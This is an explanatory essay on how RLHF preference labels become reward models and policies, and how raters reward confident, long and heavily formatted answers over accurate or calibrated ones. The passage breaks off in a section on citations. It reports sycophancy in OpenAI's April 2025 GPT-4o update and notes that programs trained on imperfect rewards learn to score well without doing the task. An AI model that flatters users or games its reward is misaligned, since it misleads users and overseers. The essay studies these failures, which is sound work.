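# What human raters reward in AI answers, and what short comparisons miss

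## How a choice between two answers becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have used it, alongside other methods, to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions in a way people find helpful. In the most common version, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

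What raters notice and like partly shapes an assistant trained this way. Raters tend to favour answers that sound confident, look thorough or agree with the user, and they usually decide before anyone has checked the facts. How much these preferences affect the finished assistant depends on the steps that turn raters' choices into a trained model.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that this is hard because success in most real tasks is difficult to define formally, and a program trained on a slightly wrong rule will often find a way to score well without doing the task. Asking people to judge the results avoids the need for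 a rule. Comparing two attempts is also much easier than demonstrating a good one, and raters can recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Two research groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011, and the name RLHF appeared about a decade later.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the prompt is: "I thawed some chicken in the fridge yesterday. Can I freeze it again?"

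The model that receives this prompt has already been through two stages of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order as pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning. The model is now a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and sampling from it twice usually produces two different answers. Answer A might be "Yes, that's safe, though the meat may lose some moisture." Answer B might be "No. Never refreeze raw chicken once it has thawed, because the bacteria will already have multiplied." Answer A is correct for chicken that thawed in a refrigerator, but Answer B sounds as if it comes from experience.

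*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) sets out the basic format for storing a rater's choice between two answers. The record contains the prompt, both answers, and a single one or zero showing which answer the rater picked. It leaves out the rater's reasons, how close the decision was, and whether the rater looked anything up.

A developer then fits a reward model to a large collection of these records. The reward model is a second neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952:

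P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. To go from a known preference to a score difference, turn the formula round:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 75% preference implies a difference of 1.10, and a 90% preference implies 2.20. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability that raters prefer A, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

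For each label, the training program uses the current scores to compute the probability of the rater's choice, then adjusts the network to raise it. If 60 of 100 raters chose A on the chicken question, the best fit is a score difference of 0.41 in A's favour. A wider gap would make the 60 votes for A more probable, but the drop in probability for the other 40 would outweigh that gain. Few real pairs get close to 100 votes, so the network has to generalise from features that winning answers share across many prompts. Those features may not be the ones that made the answers good.

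A 60% split is also ambiguous. Perhaps every rater finds the choice close, or perhaps there are two camps, each quite sure of itself. Carelessness is another possibility. Cai and Li model a rater's attentiveness as a number η between 0 and 1, where p is the chance that a fully attentive rater picks A:

P(rater picks A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

A fully attentive rater (η = 1) picks A 60% of the time on a question where careful judges split 60:40 in its favor. A rater who is only 20% attentive also picks A 60% of the time on a question where careful judges would always choose A. A developer cannot distinguish the two cases using these labels alone, and the reward model learns the same small score difference, 0.41, for both.

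Next comes the policy, and here the raters drop out. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π_base the policy before this stage. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. It works as a leash, and β sets its length. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr). If A and B were equally likely at the start and β is 1, a score difference of 0.41 makes A one and a half times as likely as B, so the policy ends up with the raters' own 60:40 split.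 A larger β goes past it, which is how training can amplify a mild preference.

Two shortcuts also rely on preference labels. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the labels directly, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers to each prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

### What developers want, and what the score measures

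Three things are easy to confuse in this process: the correctness and usefulness that developers want in an answer, a rater's approval of the answer, and a reward model's prediction of that approval.

In the chicken example, A is the more correct answer, but a rater who grew up hearing that refreezing meat is dangerous may well approve of B. A reward model fitted to many such raters will predict approval for B. It might predict the same even if most raters had chosen A on this question, because raters had preferred firm warnings on hundreds of other food questions. That last mistake comes from the reward model, and more labels would help to fix it. But if the raters themselves are wrong about chicken, more labels would make the reward model reproduce their mistaken belief more faithfully.

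Shapira and colleagues also distinguish rewards based on automatic checks from rewards based on people's preferences. If a proof checker or a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves as it should) tends to reward wrong answers, the fault is in the specification, and somebody can correct it. A systematic bias in rewards based on preferences reflects tendencies among the people who supplied those preferences.

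The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, also points out that a reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and more into a single number. The lecture adds that preferences drift over time and depend on framing. On complex questions, it says, they can even be circular, with people choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a cycle, because if A outscores B and B outscores C, A must outscore C.

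For judging whether answers are any good, as opposed to popular, two measures matter most.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A model that answers 100 factual questions and gets 80 right has an accuracy of 80%. How declined questions are treated also matters. Anthropic (2026) asked its Claude models factual questions on 41 subjects and marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more right than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, and also slightly more wrong, so it must have declined fewer.

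Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model says it is "90% sure" of each of 50 answers and 45 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being highly accurate, for example if it is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence.

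A rater comparing two answers can sometimes check their accuracy, given time and a reference book, but can't check calibration, because it is a property of many answers. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence might come from a badly calibrated model, but a well-calibrated model would also get about one in ten such answers wrong.

### Who supplies the labels

The word "rater" covers people in very different positions.

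Hired raters work for the developer or for a data company, and they follow written instructions. Their employer can tell them to check facts, ignore length or prefer an honest "I don't know". It can also test them, and Cai and Li mention two common checks: "golden questions", whose correct label is already known, and repeated items, which show whether a rater is consistent. But hired raters are expensive, and because users ask about many subjects, raters often have to judge answers on subjects they know little about.

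Public comparison sites rely on volunteers. The best known, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), grew out of a 2023 project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. The operators use the votes mainly to rank whole models rather than to score single answers, but they have also released collections of votes as open data, which any developer can use to train a reward model. Visitors choose their own questions and standards, and nobody tells them to verify anything.

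Users of the product also compare answers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, which produces the same kind of record as a hired rater's choice. A user who asked about chicken because there is chicken in the fridge knows better than any hired rater what the question was for, and Cai and Li consider this the great advantage of user labels. But the company can't check users with golden questions or repeated items, because it doesn't control what they ask and can't make them answer twice. Users also have no particular reason to choose carefully.

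The thumbs-up button gives even weaker evidence of what people prefer. Users rate one answer without comparing it to another, so the click does not fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly, and most people presumably click only when something has pleased or annoyed them. Companies still train on these clicks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its model GPT-4o. OpenAI considers the signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it concluded that the signal had probably helped make this update sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The company began withdrawing the update within days.

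User preferences can help decide whether a model is released, as well as shape its training. Before releasing the update in that episode, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users and looked at their clicks and side-by-side choices. The good results helped persuade the company to release it despite the doubts of some of its own expert testers.

### Comparisons beside tests, rubrics and AI judges

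Much of the reward in current training comes from automatic checks and AI judges rather than from raters choosing between two answers. For mathematics and programming, a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how researchers have extended this approach to open-ended tasks with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. An AI judge marks an answer on each criterion and the marks combine into one reward, so the reward depends heavily on the judge. A rubric for the chicken question might give credit for stating that refreezing is safe after thawing in the fridge, and more for a warning about meat left on the counter. Answer B would score badly on this rubric, however authoritative it sounded.

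Preference labels can re-enter training through that judge. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the criteria and another applies them, and both earn reward when the verdict matches the recorded choice for a preference pair. If people made those choices, their habits become part of the rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading AI models instead score each answer on each criterion, and the judge learns to reproduce the median score. No human rater takes part in that step, although the scoring models may have learned from preference labels themselves.

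At least two large laboratories, Anthropic and Google, still use human comparisons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the safety and testing report published with those models in June 2026, Anthropic states that workers on outside platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic describes the aim of this later training as behaviour in line with its constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), compared the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 with earlier cards and found no meaningful differences in the training section. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for post-training, along with instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning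 data. A training summary for Gemini that Google (2026) prepared under European Union rules repeats the list.

It is harder to tell how OpenAI uses human comparisons. Its 2025 account of ChatGPT's training describes reward signals from many sources, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The system card for GPT-5.6 refers to information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data from the company's own models, and material that experienced professionals helped to create. Neither that summary nor the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions human comparisons. This is weak evidence that OpenAI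 has stopped using them, because the European form for the summary covers where data came from, not what the company did with it, and "user interactions" could easily include clicks and side-by-side choices.

None of these documents gives the number of comparisons or their weight against the other rewards. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Anthropic no points for disclosing its instructions to raters. The company had published instructions with its earlier RLHF research, but the assessors could not tell whether it still used them. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether raters are told to check an answer's claims or only to say which answer they prefer.

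## Confident wording and the judgement of truth

Raters overlook more errors when an answer sounds sure of itself, even if they have instructions to check its claims. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions written by several language models. One group rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. A second group looked for particular faults, such as false statements, contradictions and refusals of reasonable requests, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Nobody could work in both groups, so searching for errors could not influence the quality ratings.

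In a first round of 900 answers, the researchers estimated how much each fault lowered the quality mark. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and distortions of the source text lowered it much less. The error checkers' general impression of an answer also seemed to affect their judgement of its facts. To test attention, the researchers sometimes paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, yet the checkers reported more factual errors in them.

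In the second round, the researchers varied the tone of the answers by adding an instruction to some prompts, telling the model to sound authoritative, to sound cautious and unsure, to use technical language, or to write as if for a child. Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instructions. A third group rated how assertive and how complex each of the 1,500 answers was. The three authors checked 300 examples themselves to estimate how many errors the answers actually contained.

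| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers' count | Answers with factual errors, by the authors' count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

In ordinary answers, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the authors did. They reported more than half as many in cautious answers, but only one eleventh as many in authoritative ones. The complexity of the language hardly changed the number of factual errors they reported.

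The authors' figures are less reliable than they look. They spread their 300 examples over five styles, so each percentage rests on about 60 answers, and 24.6% is about fourteen wrong answers. That is too few to show that authoritative answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The authors also knew what they were testing for and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Still, a different judge would have to disagree with them about most of those fourteen answers to bring the figure near the crowdworkers' 2.2%.

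Pay may explain part of the gap. The error checkers earned 60p for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. They therefore typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of fault, and many probably skipped the searches.

Answers rated more assertive also tended to get higher quality marks. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, because good answers may strike people as more assertive. The third group was asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, which adds to the doubt because a persuasive answer is presumably often a good one.

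The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause. Authoritative answers got slightly higher quality marks than ordinary answers, and cautious answers got the lowest marks. But besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers therefore left refusals out of the error counts.

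Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than it raises quality. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, wrote more assertive answers than the other models did at the same quality score. Cohere's Command 52B scored well with a more modest tone. The two models differ in size, data and maker, and Cohere had also used people's quality scores to train Command, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

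### Raters mark hedges down

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four collections of preference labels that developers had used to train an open reward model. The researchers expected raters to favour expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", but these appeared slightly less often in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). The gap was larger for hedges, such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure", which appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, plain text slightly beat emphatic text, and hedged text lost slightly to both.

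So these labels are biased against answers that express doubt, but not in favour of emphatic ones. This fits Hosking and colleagues' quality ratings, where sounding authoritative raised an answer's rating only slightly and sounding cautious lowered it by more.

It is harder to say how much of the bias is a mistake, because Zhou and colleagues did not check which texts in the collections were correct. One of the four collections is also synthetic, as its name indicates. Hedged answers may lose partly because they are worse. When the same researchers gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would have done better than chance by always rejecting the hedged answer.

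To study wording apart from truth, Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game. Participants saw a question about an obscure capital city and only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". They decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and only about 10% of the time when it hedged. They also relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is". Readers therefore treat an answer as certain when it expresses no doubt, even if it doesn't claim certainty.

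This part of the study had 25 participants, all in the United States and reading English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) later extended the question to other languages.

### What a reader can tell from an explanation

A language model's wording often contains less information about its reliability than the network itself does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the network assigned to its chosen option as the model's confidence. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer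 was right.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, while the participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at spotting the wrong answers.

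On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they actually were. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. On easier questions, the same level of trust would be closer to the models' actual accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the explanations to begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", each in three lengths. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was.

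Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Their own answers did not improve, however, because they had no better answers to replace the ones they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

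These models are now old, but a larger recent experiment used answers written for the study, so its results don't depend on any particular model. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or medicine. Half the answers contained a definite error. One advised watering a snake plant every day and standing it in direct sunlight, which is likely to kill it. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase in the answer.

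Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so expressed confidence shifted people's ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects are small, about a sixth of the usual spread between participants. The small effect of correctness may be more worrying for anyone collecting preference labels, because people had at least 30 seconds with each answer and barely distinguished good advice from bad.

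Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed about what a statement of confidence means. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Trusting a confident speaker is often sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard reliable reports about both places and the other knows nothing about them. If the informed friend sounds more confident, it makes sense for the other to defer, even without hearing the reasons. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. It works when the speaker's confidence reflects what the speaker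 knows and both people want the same outcome. A used-car dealer and a buyer don't meet the second condition.

Pulford and colleagues tested the rule with pairs of students. Both looked at the same nine photographs of faces, and each had a police-style composite picture of a suspect that the other couldn't see. One composite was a good likeness of one of the faces and the other was a poor one. The pair talked for up to two minutes and earned most if both chose the right face. The student with the good likeness was more confident and persuaded the other on 61% of trials, while the student with the poor likeness did so on 32%. With simple shapes in place of faces, the figures were 86% and 8%. The rule worked about as well in text chat as face to face, which suggests that people can pick up confidence from words alone.

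Hedging in AI answers is a weak guide to whether they are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The problem was clearest with vague questions. When a question left out what it referred to, a model that answered had to guess, and those guesses were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 5.7% of such answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information.

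People lose trust in confident speakers who prove wrong. In the mock testimony of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and sometimes left the less confident witness looking more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from similar experiments that people assume confidence is a good guide until they learn how often a speaker's confidence is justified, and then judge the speaker on that record.

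This correction depends on people seeing the adviser's record. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with help from an adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. The adviser was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs, and participants learned the true weight each time. They rated the confident but wrong adviser low on credibility. In a second study, where information about the adviser's accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. Participants were also less willing to pay for an adviser's record when the adviser sounded more confident.

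Even when people know an adviser's record, they don't correct enough for overconfidence. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* discounted overconfident advisers, but by much less than would have been best. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when people played 50 rounds with Marvin and learned the result of each. In one version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and its wording was reliable after that. Players made the right choice in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones. In another version, Marvin was too hesitant about five correct answers early on, and players recovered completely, from 66% to 98%. Each version had only about 25 players, but the difference suggests that early overconfidence does more lasting harm than early doubt.

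Warren and colleagues also measured trust after participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. At that point, correctness affected trust far more than the sign of confidence did. Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after a sign of high confidence and by 0.41 after a sign of low confidence. People who saw high confidence may have started out more trusting, in which case some of the extra fall is a return to normal.

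Recent experiments on conversation come closest to a rater's position. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An AI assistant then spent up to five minutes arguing for one of the answers. Over the first four conversations, one version of the assistant always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a difference the researchers treat as no advantage for either.

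Trust began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In one experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The researchers had told the assistant to argue for a set answer and had chosen questions on which students do no better than guessing, so these figures would probably be lower for an ordinary chatbot on ordinary questions. But a rater with an unfamiliar question and no answer key is in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

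### Why one comparison cannot reveal calibration

Raters who had the correct answers could penalize false statements, but they would still tend to reward unjustified certainty.

Suppose two models give identical answers and are right 70% of the time. One model's answers always express certainty, and the other's always include "I'm 70% sure". The Brier score is a standard way to grade stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

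Always certain: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

Always 70% sure: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

More generally, a model with accuracy q that always states probability p has an average score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is 0.21 for both models here. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only when p equals q, and it is 0.09 for the model that expresses certainty.

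An ideal rater, comparing the two models one question at a time, would know the truth and always pick the answer with the better (lower) Brier score. When the shared answer is right, the certain version scores 0 and the 70% version scores 0.09, so the rater picks the certain version. When the answer is wrong, they score 1 and 0.49, so the rater picks the 70% version. The answer is right on 70% of questions, so the rater prefers the overconfident model 70% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a score difference of 0.85 in that model's favour.

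The label is misleading because it records which version won but not by how much. The certain version wins more often than it loses, but it wins by only 0.09 and loses by 0.51. Averaging the scores would show that the 70% version is better, whereas the label counts a large loss the same as a small win. A real rater, who usually doesn't know the truth, may prefer the certain version even more often.

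Common measures of calibration avoid this by using many answers. Expected calibration error, which Steyvers and colleagues used, sorts answers into bands by stated confidence. It then takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

If a well-calibrated model marked ten answers "90% sure", it would get three or more wrong only about 7% of the time. Even ten answers can therefore give a rater reason to doubt a model's stated confidence, but only if the rater sees all ten from the same model and learns which were wrong.

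Good calibration is also not enough to make a model's stated confidence useful. The model that always gives 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. A better model might give 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and be right at those rates. Its accuracy would still be 70%, but its Brier score would fall to 0.15. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this ability to separate right from wrong answers discrimination, and finds that models' confidence signals typically have an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Declining to answer when confidence is low therefore prevents errors but also withholds correct answers. In one example from the paper, a model that is wrong 25% of the time can get down to 5% this way only by withholding more than half of its correct answers.

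*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedging depends heavily on which statements are hedged. When the researchers hedged only an AI partner's wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When they placed hedges according to the partner's own uncertainty, 13 of 42 landed on correct statements, and the correctness ratings of those statements fell from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100. A rater comparing one of those 13 statements with the same statement unhedged will probably prefer the unhedged version. That choice is reasonable for the one statement, but as a training label it also counts against hedging the other 29.

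## Length, detail and formatting as signs of thoroughness

A rater who can't check an answer's claims can still see how long it is, whether it has headings and lists, and how many sources it cites. Like a confident tone, these features often accompany good answers, but a model can also produce them without doing better work.

In most large collections of votes, longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often than they lose. Length may not be the cause, because long answers often contain more useful material, and a rater who cared only about the material would still pick the longer answer most of the time. Even if length itself does sway raters, the answer they pick may be the better one. The evidence that raters choose longer answers is much stronger than the evidence that length causes the choice or that the choice is mistaken.

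### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score instead of scoring each answer. If an AI model usually writes long, neatly formatted answers, that style may account for part of its score. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, describes a way to estimate how much.

For each comparison, the researchers count the tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and lists in both answers. They turn each pair of counts into a relative difference:

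(count_A − count_B) / (count_A + count_B)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gets 0.33, and so does an answer of 1,000 tokens against one of 500. For 520 tokens against 500, the result is only 0.02. The researchers then rescale these values so that 1 means one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between two answers on the site, and add them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

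Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, each z is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ is that feature's coefficient. The regression fits the scores and coefficients together from all the votes. A model's new score estimates how well it would do against rivals whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models have equal scores and their answers have the same formatting, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a probability of winning of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or 56%, instead of 50%. A gap of two standard deviations raises the chance to 62%. One standard deviation more bold text raises it only from 50% to 50.5%.

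Formatting looks unimportant here partly because it overlaps with length. When the researchers left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so if the regression includes only one of these features, its coefficient also picks up some of the other's effect.

The adjustment changed the ranking below the top two places. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

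In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They used one of Google's Gemini models to sort the tone of each reply into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The length coefficient barely changed, at 0.2381, so a length gap of one standard deviation still gave the longer reply a 56% chance of winning. Emojis made almost no difference (−0.0039). A very positive tone helped a little (0.0285), while neutral (−0.0258) and negative (−0.0428) tones hurt a little. The more expressive Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the adjusted ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

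In the raw votes, tone seems to matter much more. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though some of that advantage probably comes from the length of the very positive answers or the models that wrote them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which the researchers attribute to users who asked to be insulted with prompts such as "Roast me".

### Coefficients from newer votes

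Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that the site has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. They used the same method in an experiment where ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors at a research conference and online compared the chatbots without knowing which was which. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting.

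| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The new estimates rest on only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, so most of the apparent changes may be due to chance. The 95% intervals for length, −0.036 to 0.370 and 0.242 to 0.559, both include the 2024 value. But both intervals for lists are above the 2024 value of 0.031, so lists probably mattered more to these voters than to Chatbot Arena's voters in 2024. However, all the chatbots were fairly small, and many of the voters were presumably researchers.

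A much larger set of recent votes comes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 French-language votes on 116 models, adjusting for length, formatting, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure together. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's odds of winning by 8.3%, and the same increase in bold text raised them by 11.0%. Between two otherwise equal answers, this gives the longer one a 52.0% chance of winning, and the one with more bold text a 52.6% chance. The researchers measured the differences between answers in absolute rather than relative terms, so their figures are not directly comparable with Chatbot Arena's. Their estimates also depend on which other features are included in the analysis. Bold text had an effect of 27.0% when they tested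 it alone and 19.0% when they tested it alongside the other kinds of formatting.

Small effects on individual votes can move a model many places in a crowded ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th.

### Raw win rates and word counts

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes that users of the company's chat application cast during ordinary conversations. Users occasionally see two replies to their latest message, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other wins 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. The figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because users can also rate both answers good or both bad.

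These rates suggest a much larger effect than a rise from 50% to 56%, but 2,000 tokens is a gap of perhaps 1,500 words, and the rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the long answers. Scale AI makes that adjustment in its ranking, using a regression like Chatbot Arena's. Google's models wrote the longest answers on the site, and adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

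Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting features in 49,865 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones. In a separate dataset judged by GPT-4, the gaps in length and bold text were wider, and GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, a preference the researchers did not find in human raters.

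The paper's evidence about human raters is only a count. Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of answers that were identical except for one formatting feature, which is the right way to isolate its effect, but they gave those pairs only to AI judges and reward models.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a more specific sign of thoroughness than length, because they suggest that readers could check the answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied about 12,000 votes from a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Voters tended to prefer longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209).

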